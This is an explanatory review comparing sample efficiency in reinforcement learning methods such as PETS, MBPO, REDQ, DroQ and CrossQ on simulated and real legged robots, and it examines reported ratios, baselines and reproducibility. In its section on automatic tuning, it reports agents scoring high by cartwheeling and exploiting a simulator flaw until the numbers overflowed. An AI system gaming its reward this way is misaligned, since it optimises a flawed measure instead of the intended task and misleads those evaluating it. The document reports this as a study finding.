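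An optimistic planner would try it. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) introduces one called H-UCRL. At each step, its planner chooses both the agent's action and which of the outcomes plausible under the model will follow, so it judges each plan by its best plausible result. If the actual result is disappointing, the agent has at least collected data where the model was uncertain.

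An agent that explores in this way needs to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, because it learns nothing from visiting a noisy but well-understood state. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three small prediction problems, using a model's uncertainty to choose which data points it would learn from next. On two of them, choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone led to clearly better predictions than choosing by total uncertainty. On the third there was little difference, because both kinds of uncertainty were high in the same places. The tests involved fitting a model rather than controlling an agent, so they support the principle but don't show how much PETS would gain. PETS itself learns about unfamiliar states only from its random first trial and from plans that happen to lead there.

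## What the PETS experiments showed

Chua and colleagues compared PETS with three model-free methods and several model-based ones on four simulated tasks. The ratios of 8 and 125 depend on several choices in that comparison.

### The tasks and the baselines

All four tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In cartpole, a cart has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. Reacher and pusher use the seven-joint arm of a simulated PR2, a research robot. The arm has to reach a target in reacher and push an object to a target in pusher. The half-cheetah has to run as fast as it can.

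| Task | State variables | Action variables | Length of a time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 | 0.02 seconds |
| Reacher | 14 | 7 | 0.01 seconds |
| Pusher | 14 | 7 | 0.01 seconds |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.01 seconds |

The model-free baselines were PPO, SAC and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an older actor-critic method that also trains from a replay buffer. Chua and colleagues ran public code from OpenAI for PPO and DDPG, and obtained the data for SAC from its authors.

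One model-based baseline, reimplemented for these experiments, was Nagabandi and colleagues' hybrid method, which plans with a single network and can then hand over to a model-free learner. The other three used Gaussian processes. The strongest was GP-MM, a slightly modified version of a planner by Kamthe and Deisenroth. It uses moment matching (the "MM"), which replaces the predicted distribution of states at each step with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

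### Results on the four tasks

PETS reached PPO's asymptotic performance in fewer than 100 trials on every task. On the half-cheetah, 100 trials of 1,000 steps come to 100,000 samples, or about 17 minutes of simulated time. PETS also achieved much higher final performance than the single-network method.

On the half-cheetah task, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO. If PETS used all 100,000 samples, SAC would have needed 800,000, or a little over two hours of simulated time, and PPO 12.5 million, or almost 35 hours.

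GP-MM did slightly better than PETS on cartpole, the task with the fewest state variables. GP-MM's computation grows with the cube of the number of time steps and the square of the number of state variables, so Chua and colleagues couldn't run it on the other three tasks.

Taken at face value, the two ratios also imply that PPO needed about 16 times as many samples as SAC, so much of PETS's 125-fold advantage over PPO probably reflects PPO's poor reuse of data. The 8-fold advantage over SAC is a better indication of how much the model and planner added.

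The factor of 8 for SAC is uncertain. The abstract of a workshop version of the paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials*, gives 25 instead, while the ratio for PPO is 125 in both versions. The change therefore probably comes from the SAC data or from the return used for the comparison. Chua and colleagues don't state that return or the sample counts in their text, so readers can't recompute the ratios from it.

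"Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models" compares PETS with PPO's asymptotic performance in its results section, but extends the claim to SAC in its conclusion. The difference matters because PETS might reach PPO's final level quickly and still fall short of what SAC achieves with more data.

### Which parts of PETS mattered

Chua and colleagues then replaced parts of PETS to see which of them it needed. They compared four types of model:

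| Model | Number of networks | Predicts a variance? | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ensemble (PE) | 5 | Yes | 1 |
| Probabilistic network (P) | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| Deterministic ensemble (DE) | 5 | No | 3 |
| Deterministic network (D) | 1 | No | 4 |

The probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except cartpole. The single probabilistic network and the ensemble of deterministic networks came close behind, and the single deterministic network was worst. A linear model could not control the half-cheetah.

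One network with a predicted variance beat five networks without one, which is surprising because the variance represents randomness in the environment and the main experiments added no noise to the simulators. But predicting the variance also changes what a network learns. Suppose its typical error is 1.0 when a foot lands and 0.1 while the foot is in the air. Under squared error, a landing adds 100 times as much to the loss, so training concentrates on landings. PETS's loss divides each squared error by the variance predicted for it, so once the variances fit the data, landings and moments in the air have equal weight. This could explain the benefit, though Chua and colleagues did not test it separately.

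The way PETS carries uncertainty forward through a plan mattered much less. Chua and colleagues replaced its 20 particles in turn with moment matching, a version that applies moment matching only to the disagreement between networks, and a planner that follows the average prediction and ignores uncertainty. The differences were mostly small. Moment matching did well on simple tasks but was unreliable on the half-cheetah. One possible reason is that if half the particles have the cheetah on its feet and half have it on its back, a single Gaussian places many of them in between, in a position that no network predicted.

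Ignoring uncertainty harmed PILCO far more than it harmed PETS, probably because PILCO optimises a complete controller before running it, whereas PETS replans at every step.

Most of PETS's advantage over a planner with one deterministic network seems to come from training a better model. Simulating many possible futures with that model added little. However, the ranking is based on final performance, so it doesn't show how many samples each part saved.

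Accounting for uncertainty during planning made more difference in two additional tests. In one, Chua and colleagues varied the planning horizon on the half-cheetah. Planners with deterministic predictions did badly when the horizon was too long, while those with probabilistic predictions tolerated it. In the other, they added random noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20 per cent of the permitted range. Probabilistic ensembles scored higher and varied less between runs. On cartpole with 10 per cent noise, planners generally performed consistently only when they had both the probabilistic ensemble and some way of carrying uncertainty forward. Real robots have noisy motors, so the particles may help them more than the main experiments suggest.

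### How fair the comparison was

The published learning curves show the best return that each run had reached so far, averaged over ten runs. Chua and colleagues chose this measure for visual clarity. Such a curve can never fall, so it hides trials in which the agent got worse, and a lucky trial can raise it even if the agent has not improved. For example, if an agent's returns stay normally distributed with a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, about 16 per cent of its trials will exceed 5,000, and its best return will pass that threshold after about six trials on average.

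This makes an erratic learner, which PETS may be, look faster than it is. But the same rule can also work against PETS, because a method that runs for 10,000 trials has many more chances of a lucky result than one that runs for 100. If Chua and colleagues plotted PPO in the same way, its final level is also too high, and PETS had to match that level.

Using SAC data from its developers probably helped SAC, since they had every reason to run it well. But the two experiments may have used different versions of the simulator or measured returns differently, which could favour either method. Even descriptions of the half-cheetah vary. Chua and colleagues list 17 state variables, while *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) lists 18 for its own experiments with PETS.

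PETS was given the reward function, which was clearly an advantage because it could calculate the reward even of states it had never visited. On the half-cheetah this advantage may be small, since a network can easily learn that speed brings reward. Still, a learned reward function would add errors that the planner could exploit. The hand-written input transformations also favoured PETS, because they supplied knowledge about angles that a network would otherwise have to learn from data.

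PETS also had an advantage in tuning. Chua and colleagues used their comparisons of models and planners to design the algorithm, and they chose smaller networks for the half-cheetah than for the other tasks. The ratios do not include the samples they used for this. They report no similar search for settings that would make PPO or DDPG learn from little data. REDQ, a later model-free method, gained a lot of sample efficiency by making 20 updates per sample, while the original SAC makes one.

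Sample counts also leave out the computation PETS uses for planning. At 1.5 million predictions per decision, 100,000 decisions take 150 billion predictions. SAC would process about 205 million stored samples in 800,000 updates of 256 samples each. The networks differ in size, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Comparing the methods by samples alone therefore overstates the advantage of PETS when computing time is scarce. It also doesn't show what a model-free method could have done with that much computation.

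Chua and colleagues put GP-MM, their version of Kamthe and Deisenroth's model-based planner, at a disadvantage by updating its Gaussian process only at the end of each trial, as they did with PETS. The original planner updates after every step, so it can use new data within the same trial. With those updates, GP-MM's small lead on cartpole might have been larger.

Most of these choices favour PETS, but they probably can't explain a 125-fold gap, even together with PPO's poor reuse of data. The 8-fold gap to SAC is less certain, because more updates per sample or a different threshold could change it considerably.

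### A reimplementation without the extra information

Pineda and colleagues reimplemented PETS for MBRL-Lib. In their main tests, they removed two of its advantages by making it learn the reward function from data and giving it the simulator's observations without hand-written transformations. They compared it with MBPO, which trains a policy on short simulated rollouts, in ten runs each on three tasks.

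PETS and MBPO performed about equally well on cartpole and a pendulum task, although PETS was less stable on the pendulum. On the half-cheetah, PETS was consistently worse.

PETS did better on half-cheetah when Pineda and colleagues gave it the true reward function and the transformations, but its results still fell short of those from the original code. The team had so much trouble reproducing the original performance that they left out a direct comparison, even though Calandra, who co-wrote the PETS paper, worked on the library with them.

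The library may have had a problem with the half-cheetah task, so the original results were not necessarily wrong. Its version of MBPO also scored well below the original MBPO on that task, although it matched the original on most others. The attempt to reproduce PETS does show that its performance depends on details that are hard to recover from a description of the algorithm, so the factors of 8 and 125 are poor predictions of what a new user will get.

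In the reimplementation, PETS learned faster on cartpole with deterministic ensembles than with probabilistic ones, but probabilistic ensembles worked better on the other two tasks. Chua and colleagues had also found cartpole to be the exception, so the benefit of predicting a variance may depend on how complicated the motion is.

### Tuning PETS automatically

Some of those details are hyperparameters, the settings that a programmer chooses before training. PETS has many, including the networks' learning rate and number of passes over the data after each trial, and the planner's horizon and number of candidate plans.

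Zhang and colleagues, who included Chua and Calandra, used search programs to choose these settings. The simplest tried random combinations. Hyperband ran many combinations briefly and continued only the best. Population-based training trained many agents at once and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, with slightly altered settings, so it could change the settings during training.

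Compared with the settings that a human expert had tuned for the original PETS, automatic tuning raised the final return by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and tenfold on the half-cheetah. The gains were often smaller on simpler tasks.

Much of the tenfold gain came from tuned agents that turned continuous cartwheels instead of running, which let them go much faster. A flaw in the simulator allowed their speed to grow without limit until the numbers became too large and the simulation crashed. The best agents scored around 50,000, while many others that learned to run fast without cartwheeling scored about 10,000. If the expert's settings gave a tenth of the top score, or about 5,000, then tuning roughly doubled the score for ordinary running, and cartwheeling accounted for the remaining fivefold increase.

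Pineda and colleagues also crashed the half-cheetah simulation, using a planner that had access to the simulator instead of a learned model. The numbers overflowed after 679 steps, when the planner had collected a reward of 20,216. Very high returns on the half-cheetah thus partly measure how well a method exploits the simulator. The ratios of 8 and 125 are probably unaffected, because returns in the original settings stayed far below the scores at which Zhang and colleagues saw crashes.

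These results still bear on sample efficiency, because good settings did not carry over from one task to another, and settings that changed during training did not carry over reliably even to a new run of the same task. When the search programs kept the network settings fixed during training, the agent learned almost nothing with most of the combinations they tried, and returns were close to zero. A weak planner did less harm than an inaccurate model and usually still gave mediocre results.

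The best settings also depended on how long the agent trained. Zhang and colleagues ranked combinations of settings after short and long runs, and the two rankings often had little in common or were even reversed. A setting that looks best after 33 trials may be a poor choice for 300, which makes it hard to save samples by tuning on short runs.

Tuning can use more data than PETS saves. Zhang and colleagues' random search tried 40 combinations. At 300 trials of 1,000 steps for each combination, that takes 12 million samples, almost as many as the 12.5 million that PPO would have needed in the calculation above. Model-free methods need tuning too, so this doesn't reverse the comparison. But a person with a new robot and no simulator would have to count those samples, and neither published ratio includes them.

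### A plateau with more data

PETS looks best when samples are scarce. In *Planning with Exploration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained four model-based and two model-free methods for a million steps on four tasks, with PETS and SAC among the baselines. The model-based methods had stopped improving by about 400,000 steps, while the model-free methods kept improving and eventually overtook them.

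The hypothetical planner with a ceiling of 6,000 followed the same pattern. A method that needs 8 times fewer samples to reach one level of performance therefore may not keep that advantage at higher levels.

Wang and colleagues call the plateau a dynamics bottleneck and trace it to errors in the reward that an agent predicts for its plans. These errors lead it to choose a mediocre plan. It then collects samples mostly from mediocre behaviour, and training on more of them doesn't correct the model where better behaviour would lead. They derive an upper limit on the gap between a plan's real and predicted reward:

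(1 − γ^H) · ε_r / (1 − γ) + 2 · r_max · (γ − γ^H) · ε_m / (1 − γ)

Here H is the planning horizon, r_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and ε_r is the largest error in a predicted reward. The model error ε_m is the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

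The formula is little help in estimating the size of the error in these simulators. Without noise, the real next state is a single point. Any Gaussian prediction, however narrow, gives that point a probability of zero, so ε_m is 1. With γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 30 steps, the second term is then about 50 times r_max. The largest total reward for such a plan is only 26 times r_max, so the limit holds without ruling anything out.

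Wang and colleagues focus on the first term, the error in predicted rewards. That term is zero for the original PETS because the programmer supplies the true reward function. If its performance levels off, the cause must be the dynamics model, the search for plans or the data the agent collects.

Pineda and colleagues give an example in which the training data seem to be the source of the model's errors. They trained a model on half-cheetah data that a planner had collected, then tested it on data from a SAC agent. The model predicted badly around the SAC agent's better trajectories. It had been fitted to the planner's behaviour, which included no examples of faster running.

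As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose making the planner explore. Their method, MOPE2, uses the same type of ensemble as PETS, with a learned reward function, and adds a bonus for plans whose next states are hard to predict. The bonus has zero weight at first, because an untrained model is a poor guide to what is worth exploring, and the weight then increases steadily up to a limit. They report that this reduces the bottleneck and makes the method more sample-efficient than earlier model-based and model-free methods. The bonus doesn't distinguish between states that are hard to predict because of noise and those that are hard to predict because data is missing. This matters little in a simulator without noise but could mislead a real robot.

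### A task whose reward keeps changing

PETS had a much larger advantage in another group's experiment, where the agent had to learn what counted as success while learning to act. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, trained agents to fly a simulated jet in a desired way relative to another aircraft. After each episode, their system paired the new flight with earlier ones, collected a preference for each pair, and fitted a new reward function to all the preferences so far. The agent then tried to maximise the updated reward.

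Earlier work on this approach had used SAC. When Bewley and colleagues switched to PETS, the number of training steps fell by "multiple orders of magnitude", and training also took less time. Planning that needs a lot of computation can therefore shorten training overall if it removes enough episodes.

This setting suits a planner unusually well, because PETS can keep its model when the reward changes, while SAC has to relearn its value estimates. Supplying the reward function doesn't give PETS an unfair advantage here, because the system has to learn one for any agent it trains. The saving is therefore good evidence for reusing a model when goals change, but the same saving can't be assumed for a task like the half-cheetah, where the reward is fixed from the start.

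## MBPO and REDQ: the same robot tasks with and without a model

PETS chooses each action by search and never trains a policy, and model-free methods overtook it once they had enough data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, kept its type of model but used it to produce extra training data for SAC. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), needed far fewer samples than SAC on several simulated walking tasks. MBPO trains its policy with SAC, but it also made 20 to 40 updates per real sample, while SAC made one, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the model. In 2021, a method called REDQ made 20 updates per sample without a model and did about as well as MBPO on the same tasks.

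### How MBPO trains a policy on short simulations

MBPO's model is a PETS-style ensemble of seven networks that also learn to predict the reward, so nobody has to supply a reward function. The method works as follows:

1. Train the ensemble on all the real samples collected so far.
2. Take one real step with the current policy and store the sample in a replay buffer.
3. Draw 400 states at random from the buffer. From each one, simulate k steps with the current policy and the model, and store the simulated samples in a second buffer.
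4. Update SAC's policy and value functions 20 to 40 times, mostly on simulated samples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 real steps, then return to step 1.

At every simulated step, MBPO picks one of the seven networks at random, as PETS does in its TS1 version.

Several earlier methods started their simulations at the beginning of the task and had to predict everything that followed. Because errors build up over long simulations, researchers often tested these methods on shortened tasks. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (2018), for example, reports using 10 to 100 times less data than model-free methods, but with episodes of 200 steps instead of the usual 1,000. MBPO starts its simulations from states the robot has already reached, so it can practise the 900th step of an episode without predicting the 899 steps before it.

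Even a one-step rollout provides data that replay does not, because the model can predict the results of actions the robot never tried in that state.

### A bound that argues against using the model

Janner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a policy which improves in the model also improves in reality. Let η[π] be the real return of a policy π and η̂[π] its return in the model. They prove that

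η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − C, where C = 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1−γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1−γ)

The real return is at least the predicted return minus a penalty C. The penalty grows with the model's error ε_m, measured on states that the data-collecting policy visits, and with ε_π, the largest difference between that policy and the new one. Both are total variation distances, and r_max is again the largest possible reward in one step. If the policy's return in the model improves by more than C, its real return must also improve.

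This guarantee is very weak. With γ = 0.99 and both errors at only 0.01, C is 598 times r_max, while the largest possible discounted return is 100 times r_max, so no improvement in return under the model could exceed C.

Short rollouts from real states avoid simulating the whole task, and for these the penalty becomes

2 r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π / (1−γ) + k (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1−γ) ]

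As the rollout length k grows, the terms with γ^k shrink because the simulated data depend more on the new policy and less on the old one. But the last term grows because every simulated step adds error.

Apart from the common factor 2 r_max, one more step lowers the shrinking terms by γ^k ε_π / (1−γ) and raises the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1−γ). Since γ^k is never more than 1, the increase is always at least twice the decrease, even for a model that makes no errors on its training data (ε_m = 0). The penalty is therefore smallest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

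The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the model gets much worse as soon as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues tested this assumption. They trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error as the policy moved away from the original. The error rose, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

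They then put the model's error under the new policy, ε_m′, directly into the bound:

2 r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1−γ)² + γ^k ε_π / (1−γ) + k ε_m′ / (1−γ) ]

Now one more step is worthwhile whenever γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and invented errors, the best rollout length is:

| Policy change ε_π | Model error under the new policy ε_m′ | Best k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 11 |
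| 0.10 | 0.05 | 69 |

The MBPO paper estimates ε_m′ as ε_m plus ε_π times a measured slope, the rate at which the model's error rises as the policy changes. The earlier bound in effect sets this slope to 2. The slope must be below 1 for even one simulated step to be worthwhile.

This supports using short rollouts but doesn't give a way to calculate their length. Like the formula in *Planning with Exploration*, the improved bound fails in a simulator without noise, where ε_m′ is 1 and the bound, taken literally, never favours using the model. The measurements used the model's training loss instead, which avoids this problem but isn't the quantity in the theorem. In practice, the team chose a schedule for k for each task. On the hopper, k rose from 1 to 15 during training, and on some other tasks it rose to 25.

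### How many samples MBPO saved

Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with SAC, PPO, PETS and two other model-based methods on standard MuJoCo tasks with full 1,000-step episodes, using five runs each. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 samples as SAC did after 3 million. It learned the one-legged hopper in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time and the two-legged Walker2d in 40 minutes. Its final returns were similar to those of the best model-free methods.

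MBPO learned faster than both PPO and PETS, though no ratio is given for either one specifically. On some tasks, it learned about ten times as fast as model-free methods. PETS had difficulty with robots as complicated as the Ant.

A later experiment gives more detail on the saving over SAC. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, the paper that introduced REDQ, ran MBPO again with its authors' code and compared it with their own runs of SAC. (This is a different Chen from the one who co-wrote *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.) They list how many samples SAC needed to reach certain returns, and what MBPO had achieved halfway through training and at the end. Together, these numbers allow a rough estimate:

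| Task and target return | Samples for SAC | Samples for MBPO | MBPO's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3,500 | 933,000 | more than 125,000 | unknown |
| Walker2d, 3,500 | 440,000 | 150,000 to 300,000 | 1.5- to 3-fold |
| Ant, 5,000 | 771,000 | 150,000 to 300,000 | 2.6- to 5-fold |
| Humanoid, 5,000 | 945,000 | more than 300,000 | unknown |

On the hopper and the humanoid, MBPO's training ended before it reached the target, with average returns of 3,131 and 4,199. SAC's average returns at that point were 2,404 and 1,633.

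The saving on the Ant is at most about half the original tenfold figure. One likely reason is the choice of target. MBPO ended at 5,774 in this experiment, and SAC may need a very long time to gain the last few hundred points. The two teams' runs of SAC may also have differed.

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) also found that MBPO outperformed SAC on six tasks from the same family, this time with one-step rollouts, but that MBPO failed on six tasks from another suite.

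### MBPO without its model

Janner and colleagues tested whether MBPO learned faster because of its model or because of its extra updates. On the hopper task, they ran SAC with as many updates per sample as MBPO but no simulated data. SAC learned only slightly faster than before and didn't come close to MBPO, so they attributed MBPO's faster learning to its model. They argued that SAC overfits when it trains too often on the same few samples, and that simulated samples reduce that risk.

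The model didn't have to predict far ahead. On the hopper, one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these led to worse policies than short ones, and with 500-step rollouts the agent couldn't learn effectively.

Short rollouts also seem to limit model exploitation. On the hopper, the model's predicted returns for a trained policy closely matched the policy's real returns. On the other tasks the model tended to predict returns that were too low, whereas exploitation would make them too high.

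The test shows that more updates don't help ordinary SAC much. A modified SAC could still make good use of them, and REDQ is one that does.

### How REDQ works

REDQ stands for randomized ensembled double Q-learning. It changes SAC in three ways:

- It makes 20 updates of its value functions per real sample, all on real data from the replay buffer.
- It trains ten value functions instead of two, each starting from different random weights.
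- To compute a training target, it draws two of the ten at random and uses the lower of their two estimates.

For a sample with reward r and next state s′, the policy proposes a next action a′, and all ten value functions train towards the same target:

y = r + γ ( min over the two drawn functions of Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) )

The last term is SAC's usual bonus for staying random, and α sets its size. The policy trains on the average of all ten value functions, with just one update per sample. With two value functions and one update per sample, REDQ would be the same as SAC.

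This takes a lot of computation. REDQ trains ten networks 20 times, which makes 200 value-network updates per real sample, while SAC makes two.

### Why SAC fails with 20 updates

Chen and colleagues measured the error in the value functions' estimates. They ran the current policy from various states and subtracted the returns it earned from the estimates. They then calculated the mean and standard deviation of these errors across states and actions.

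The standard deviation matters because the policy only depends on how the estimates rank the actions. Suppose three actions have true values of 10, 9 and 5. If every estimate is 3 too low, the estimates are 7, 6 and 2, and the agent still picks the best action. If the errors are −1.5, +1.5 and 0, the average error is zero, but the estimates are 8.5, 10.5 and 5, and the agent picks the second-best action.

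With 20 updates per sample, SAC's errors were very uneven, and their average fluctuated during training. SAC did badly on the Ant and the humanoid, the two hardest tasks. On the Ant, 5 or 10 updates helped it slightly, but 20 made it much worse.

SAC computes its targets from its own value estimates for the next state, so an error in one estimate spreads to others. With 20 updates per sample instead of one, errors can spread through 20 times as many updates before new data can correct them.

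The errors in REDQ's value estimates stayed nearly uniform for most of training, with a small underestimate on average. REDQ needs both the ten value functions and the minimum over two of them to achieve this. A version with ten value functions but no minimum did better than SAC on the Ant and the humanoid but learned much more slowly than REDQ.

The average error depends on M, the number of value functions in the minimum. Suppose a state has two actions, both worth 0, and each value function's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. For each action, the agent takes the lowest of M estimates, then picks the action with the higher result.

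| M | Average value of the chosen action's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.56 |
| 2 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.43 |

With M = 1, the agent overestimates values for the same reason as the Q-learner in the theory of finite problems. With M = 2 the two effects almost cancel, and with M = 3 the estimate is clearly too low. Chen and colleagues prove under similar assumptions that the average error after an update depends on M but not on the total number of value functions. Adding more functions therefore makes the estimates steadier without lowering them on average. On the Ant, M = 2 worked best overall, and as few as five value functions made learning much more stable.

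### REDQ against MBPO

The comparison used the Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid tasks, with five runs per method. MBPO and REDQ both made 20 updates per sample. Chen and colleagues used the published settings for MBPO, including rollout schedules set separately for each task, and a single group of settings for REDQ on all four tasks.

| Task | Samples | SAC | MBPO | REDQ | REDQ ÷ MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
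| Hopper | 62,000 | 594 | 1,919 | 3,278 | 1.71 |
| Hopper | 125,000 | 2,404 | 3,131 | 3,517 | 1.12 |
| Walker2d | 150,000 | 760 | 3,308 | 3,544 | 1.07 |
| Walker2d | 300,000 | 2,556 | 3,537 | 4,589 | 1.30 |
| Ant | 150,000 | 1,245 | 4,388 | 4,803 | 1.09 |
| Ant | 300,000 | 2,485 | 5,774 | 5,369 | 0.93 |
| Humanoid | 150,000 | 674 | 1,604 | 2,641 | 1.65 |
| Humanoid | 300,000 | 1,633 | 4,199 | 4,674 | 1.11 |

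Averaged over the four tasks, REDQ's return was 1.4 times MBPO's halfway through training and 1.1 times at the end. MBPO was ahead only on the Ant at the end. These ratios compare returns, not the number of samples each method needed. Several of the gaps are small for an average of five runs, and REDQ's designers ran the comparison, so it is safer to conclude that REDQ was about as good as MBPO than that it was better.

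To reach the target returns in the earlier table, SAC needed 8 times as many samples as REDQ on Hopper, 3.1 times as many on Walker2d, 5 times as many on Ant and 3.7 times as many on Humanoid.

REDQ also had 26 to 70 per cent as many parameters as MBPO, depending on the task, and MBPO took roughly 75 per cent longer to run on the same graphics card.

### DroQ: most of the benefit with two value functions

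REDQ is still slower to run than SAC. In *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) replaced REDQ's ten value functions with two that use dropout and layer normalization, and called the result DroQ.

Dropout switches off random units in a network each time it makes a prediction, so one network behaves like many slightly different ones. Layer normalization rescales the signals inside the network to keep them within a steady range. DroQ still makes 20 updates per sample and takes the lower of two estimates.

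DroQ learned about as fast as REDQ overall, but did slightly better on the hopper and slightly worse on the humanoid. It ran more than twice as fast, with a fifth of the parameters and a third of the peak memory. On the Ant and the humanoid, it did much worse when Hiraoka and colleagues removed either dropout or layer normalization.

(They also write that REDQ runs 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as MBPO and cite the REDQ paper for it. That doesn't fit with MBPO taking 75 per cent longer, and 1.1 and 1.4 are the REDQ paper's ratios for returns, so this may be a mix-up.)

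### Learning to walk on a real robot

In 2022, two teams at Berkeley trained the same type of real robot, the four-legged Unitree A1, to walk without first practising in a simulator. One team used a model-free method and the other a model-based one.

*A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) used a method based on DroQ that updates the value functions 20 times between actions. The robot learned to walk on a flat floor from fewer than 20,000 samples in each of four runs. At 20 actions per second, that is about 17 minutes of data, or 20 minutes including interruptions. It also learned to walk on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail with about the same amount of data.

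*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained a robot with Dreamer, a model-based method. Dreamer compresses the sensor readings into a short code, learns to predict how this code changes, and trains a policy on predicted sequences of 16 steps. The robot started on its back, rolled over within 5 minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. Smith and colleagues put this at 72,000 samples, 3.6 times as many as their own robot needed.

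That ratio says little about models, because the robots had to learn different things:

| | *A Walk in the Park* | *DayDreamer* |
|---|---|---|
| Method | model-free | model-based |
| Task | walk | roll over, stand up and walk |
| After a fall | a ready-made policy puts the robot back on its feet | the robot has to get up by itself |
| Samples | about 20,000 | about 72,000 |
| Runs on a flat floor | 4 | 1 |

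If the DayDreamer robot could stand after 25 minutes, it spent about 35 minutes, or 42,000 samples, learning to walk. That is still about twice the 20,000 samples used in the model-free experiment, but the DayDreamer robot had to keep practising how to get up during that time. Smith and colleagues also limited how far each joint could move from its starting position. In their simulated tests, the robot made no progress without such a limit. The 20,000 samples don't include those simulated tests or the data used to train the ready-made policy, which came from an earlier project.

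Wu and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the question either. They also trained the A1 with SAC, and the robot learned to roll over but not to stand or walk. However, they describe this baseline only as SAC, not as a version adapted for many updates, such as REDQ or DroQ.

In a simulated walking task tested by Smith and colleagues, SAC with 20 updates needed about 30,000 samples to reach the target speed, and REDQ needed about 5,000 fewer. Dropout alone did about as well as REDQ, and layer normalization alone did even better. Hiraoka and colleagues, however, found that DroQ needs both dropout and layer normalization on the Ant and humanoid tasks. The best modification seems to depend on the task, but several let SAC benefit from more updates.

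DayDreamer provides stronger evidence for using models on tasks with camera images and rare rewards. Two robot arms using Dreamer learned to move objects from one bin to another within 8 to 10 hours. The model-free methods that Wu and colleagues tried on the arms never got beyond picking up an object and dropping it in the same bin. But when a wheeled robot had to drive to a fixed spot using a camera, Dreamer and a model-free method designed for images did about equally well.

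### Fast learning with one update per sample

A method can also save samples without making many updates per sample. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained another four-legged robot, the HoneyBadger, in 8 minutes with a model-free method called CrossQ, a version of SAC that makes one update per sample. CrossQ adds batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the value networks according to the current batch of data. It also removes the target networks, the slowly changing copies of the value functions that SAC uses to compute its targets.

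In a simulation of this robot, CrossQ learned faster than SAC, REDQ and DroQ with 20 updates each, in both samples and computing time. DroQ came second and needed almost 5 times as much training time to reach the same performance. CrossQ also fell least often during training.

The 8 minutes are not directly comparable with the 20 minutes in *A Walk in the Park*. Bohlinger and colleagues used twice as many actions per second as previous work. If that means 40 instead of 20, 8 minutes amount to about 19,000 samples, almost the same as in the earlier experiment. The robots also differ, and so do the tasks, since the HoneyBadger learned to walk in any direction.

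Other recent model-free results are less informative about learning from very few samples. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) describes a method with many updates per sample that scored 4,552 on the half-cheetah after 100,000 samples, against 1,401 for SAC. But the method also had a dataset of earlier, mediocre behaviour to learn from, and it did worse than SAC on the humanoid.

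Several methods from 2026 use larger sample budgets. *FlashSAC* (2026) gives most methods a million samples and PPO 4 million, and compares them by computing time as well as by samples. *WarpSAC* (2026) includes tests with many simulated robots running in parallel, where samples can be collected quickly. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) uses 500,000 to a million samples on 73 tasks, with the same settings throughout. Its method falls between model-based and model-free learning. Like the earlier MR.Q, it uses ideas from model learning to give its value function better inputs, but it doesn't plan or train on samples generated by a model.

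### How much of the advantage came from the model

On the four tasks that Chen and colleagues tested, REDQ achieved almost all of MBPO's advantage over SAC without using a model. At the end of training on the Ant task, MBPO scored 3,289 points more than SAC, and REDQ scored 2,884 more, or 88 per cent of MBPO's lead. On the other three tasks, REDQ scored higher than MBPO.

MBPO's model was still useful, since most of the advantage on the hopper disappeared when Janner and colleagues removed the model and kept the extra updates. This is consistent with REDQ's result if learning from few samples requires many updates and something to keep them from going wrong. MBPO used simulated data for this, and REDQ used ten value functions. MBPO's advantage therefore can't be split into fixed shares for the model and the updates, because each depended on the other. Neither team reports a run of MBPO with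 one update per sample, which would show what the model contributes by itself.

CrossQ suggests that even the extra updates can be replaced. These model-free methods all train value functions more stably, which lets them learn more from the same data.

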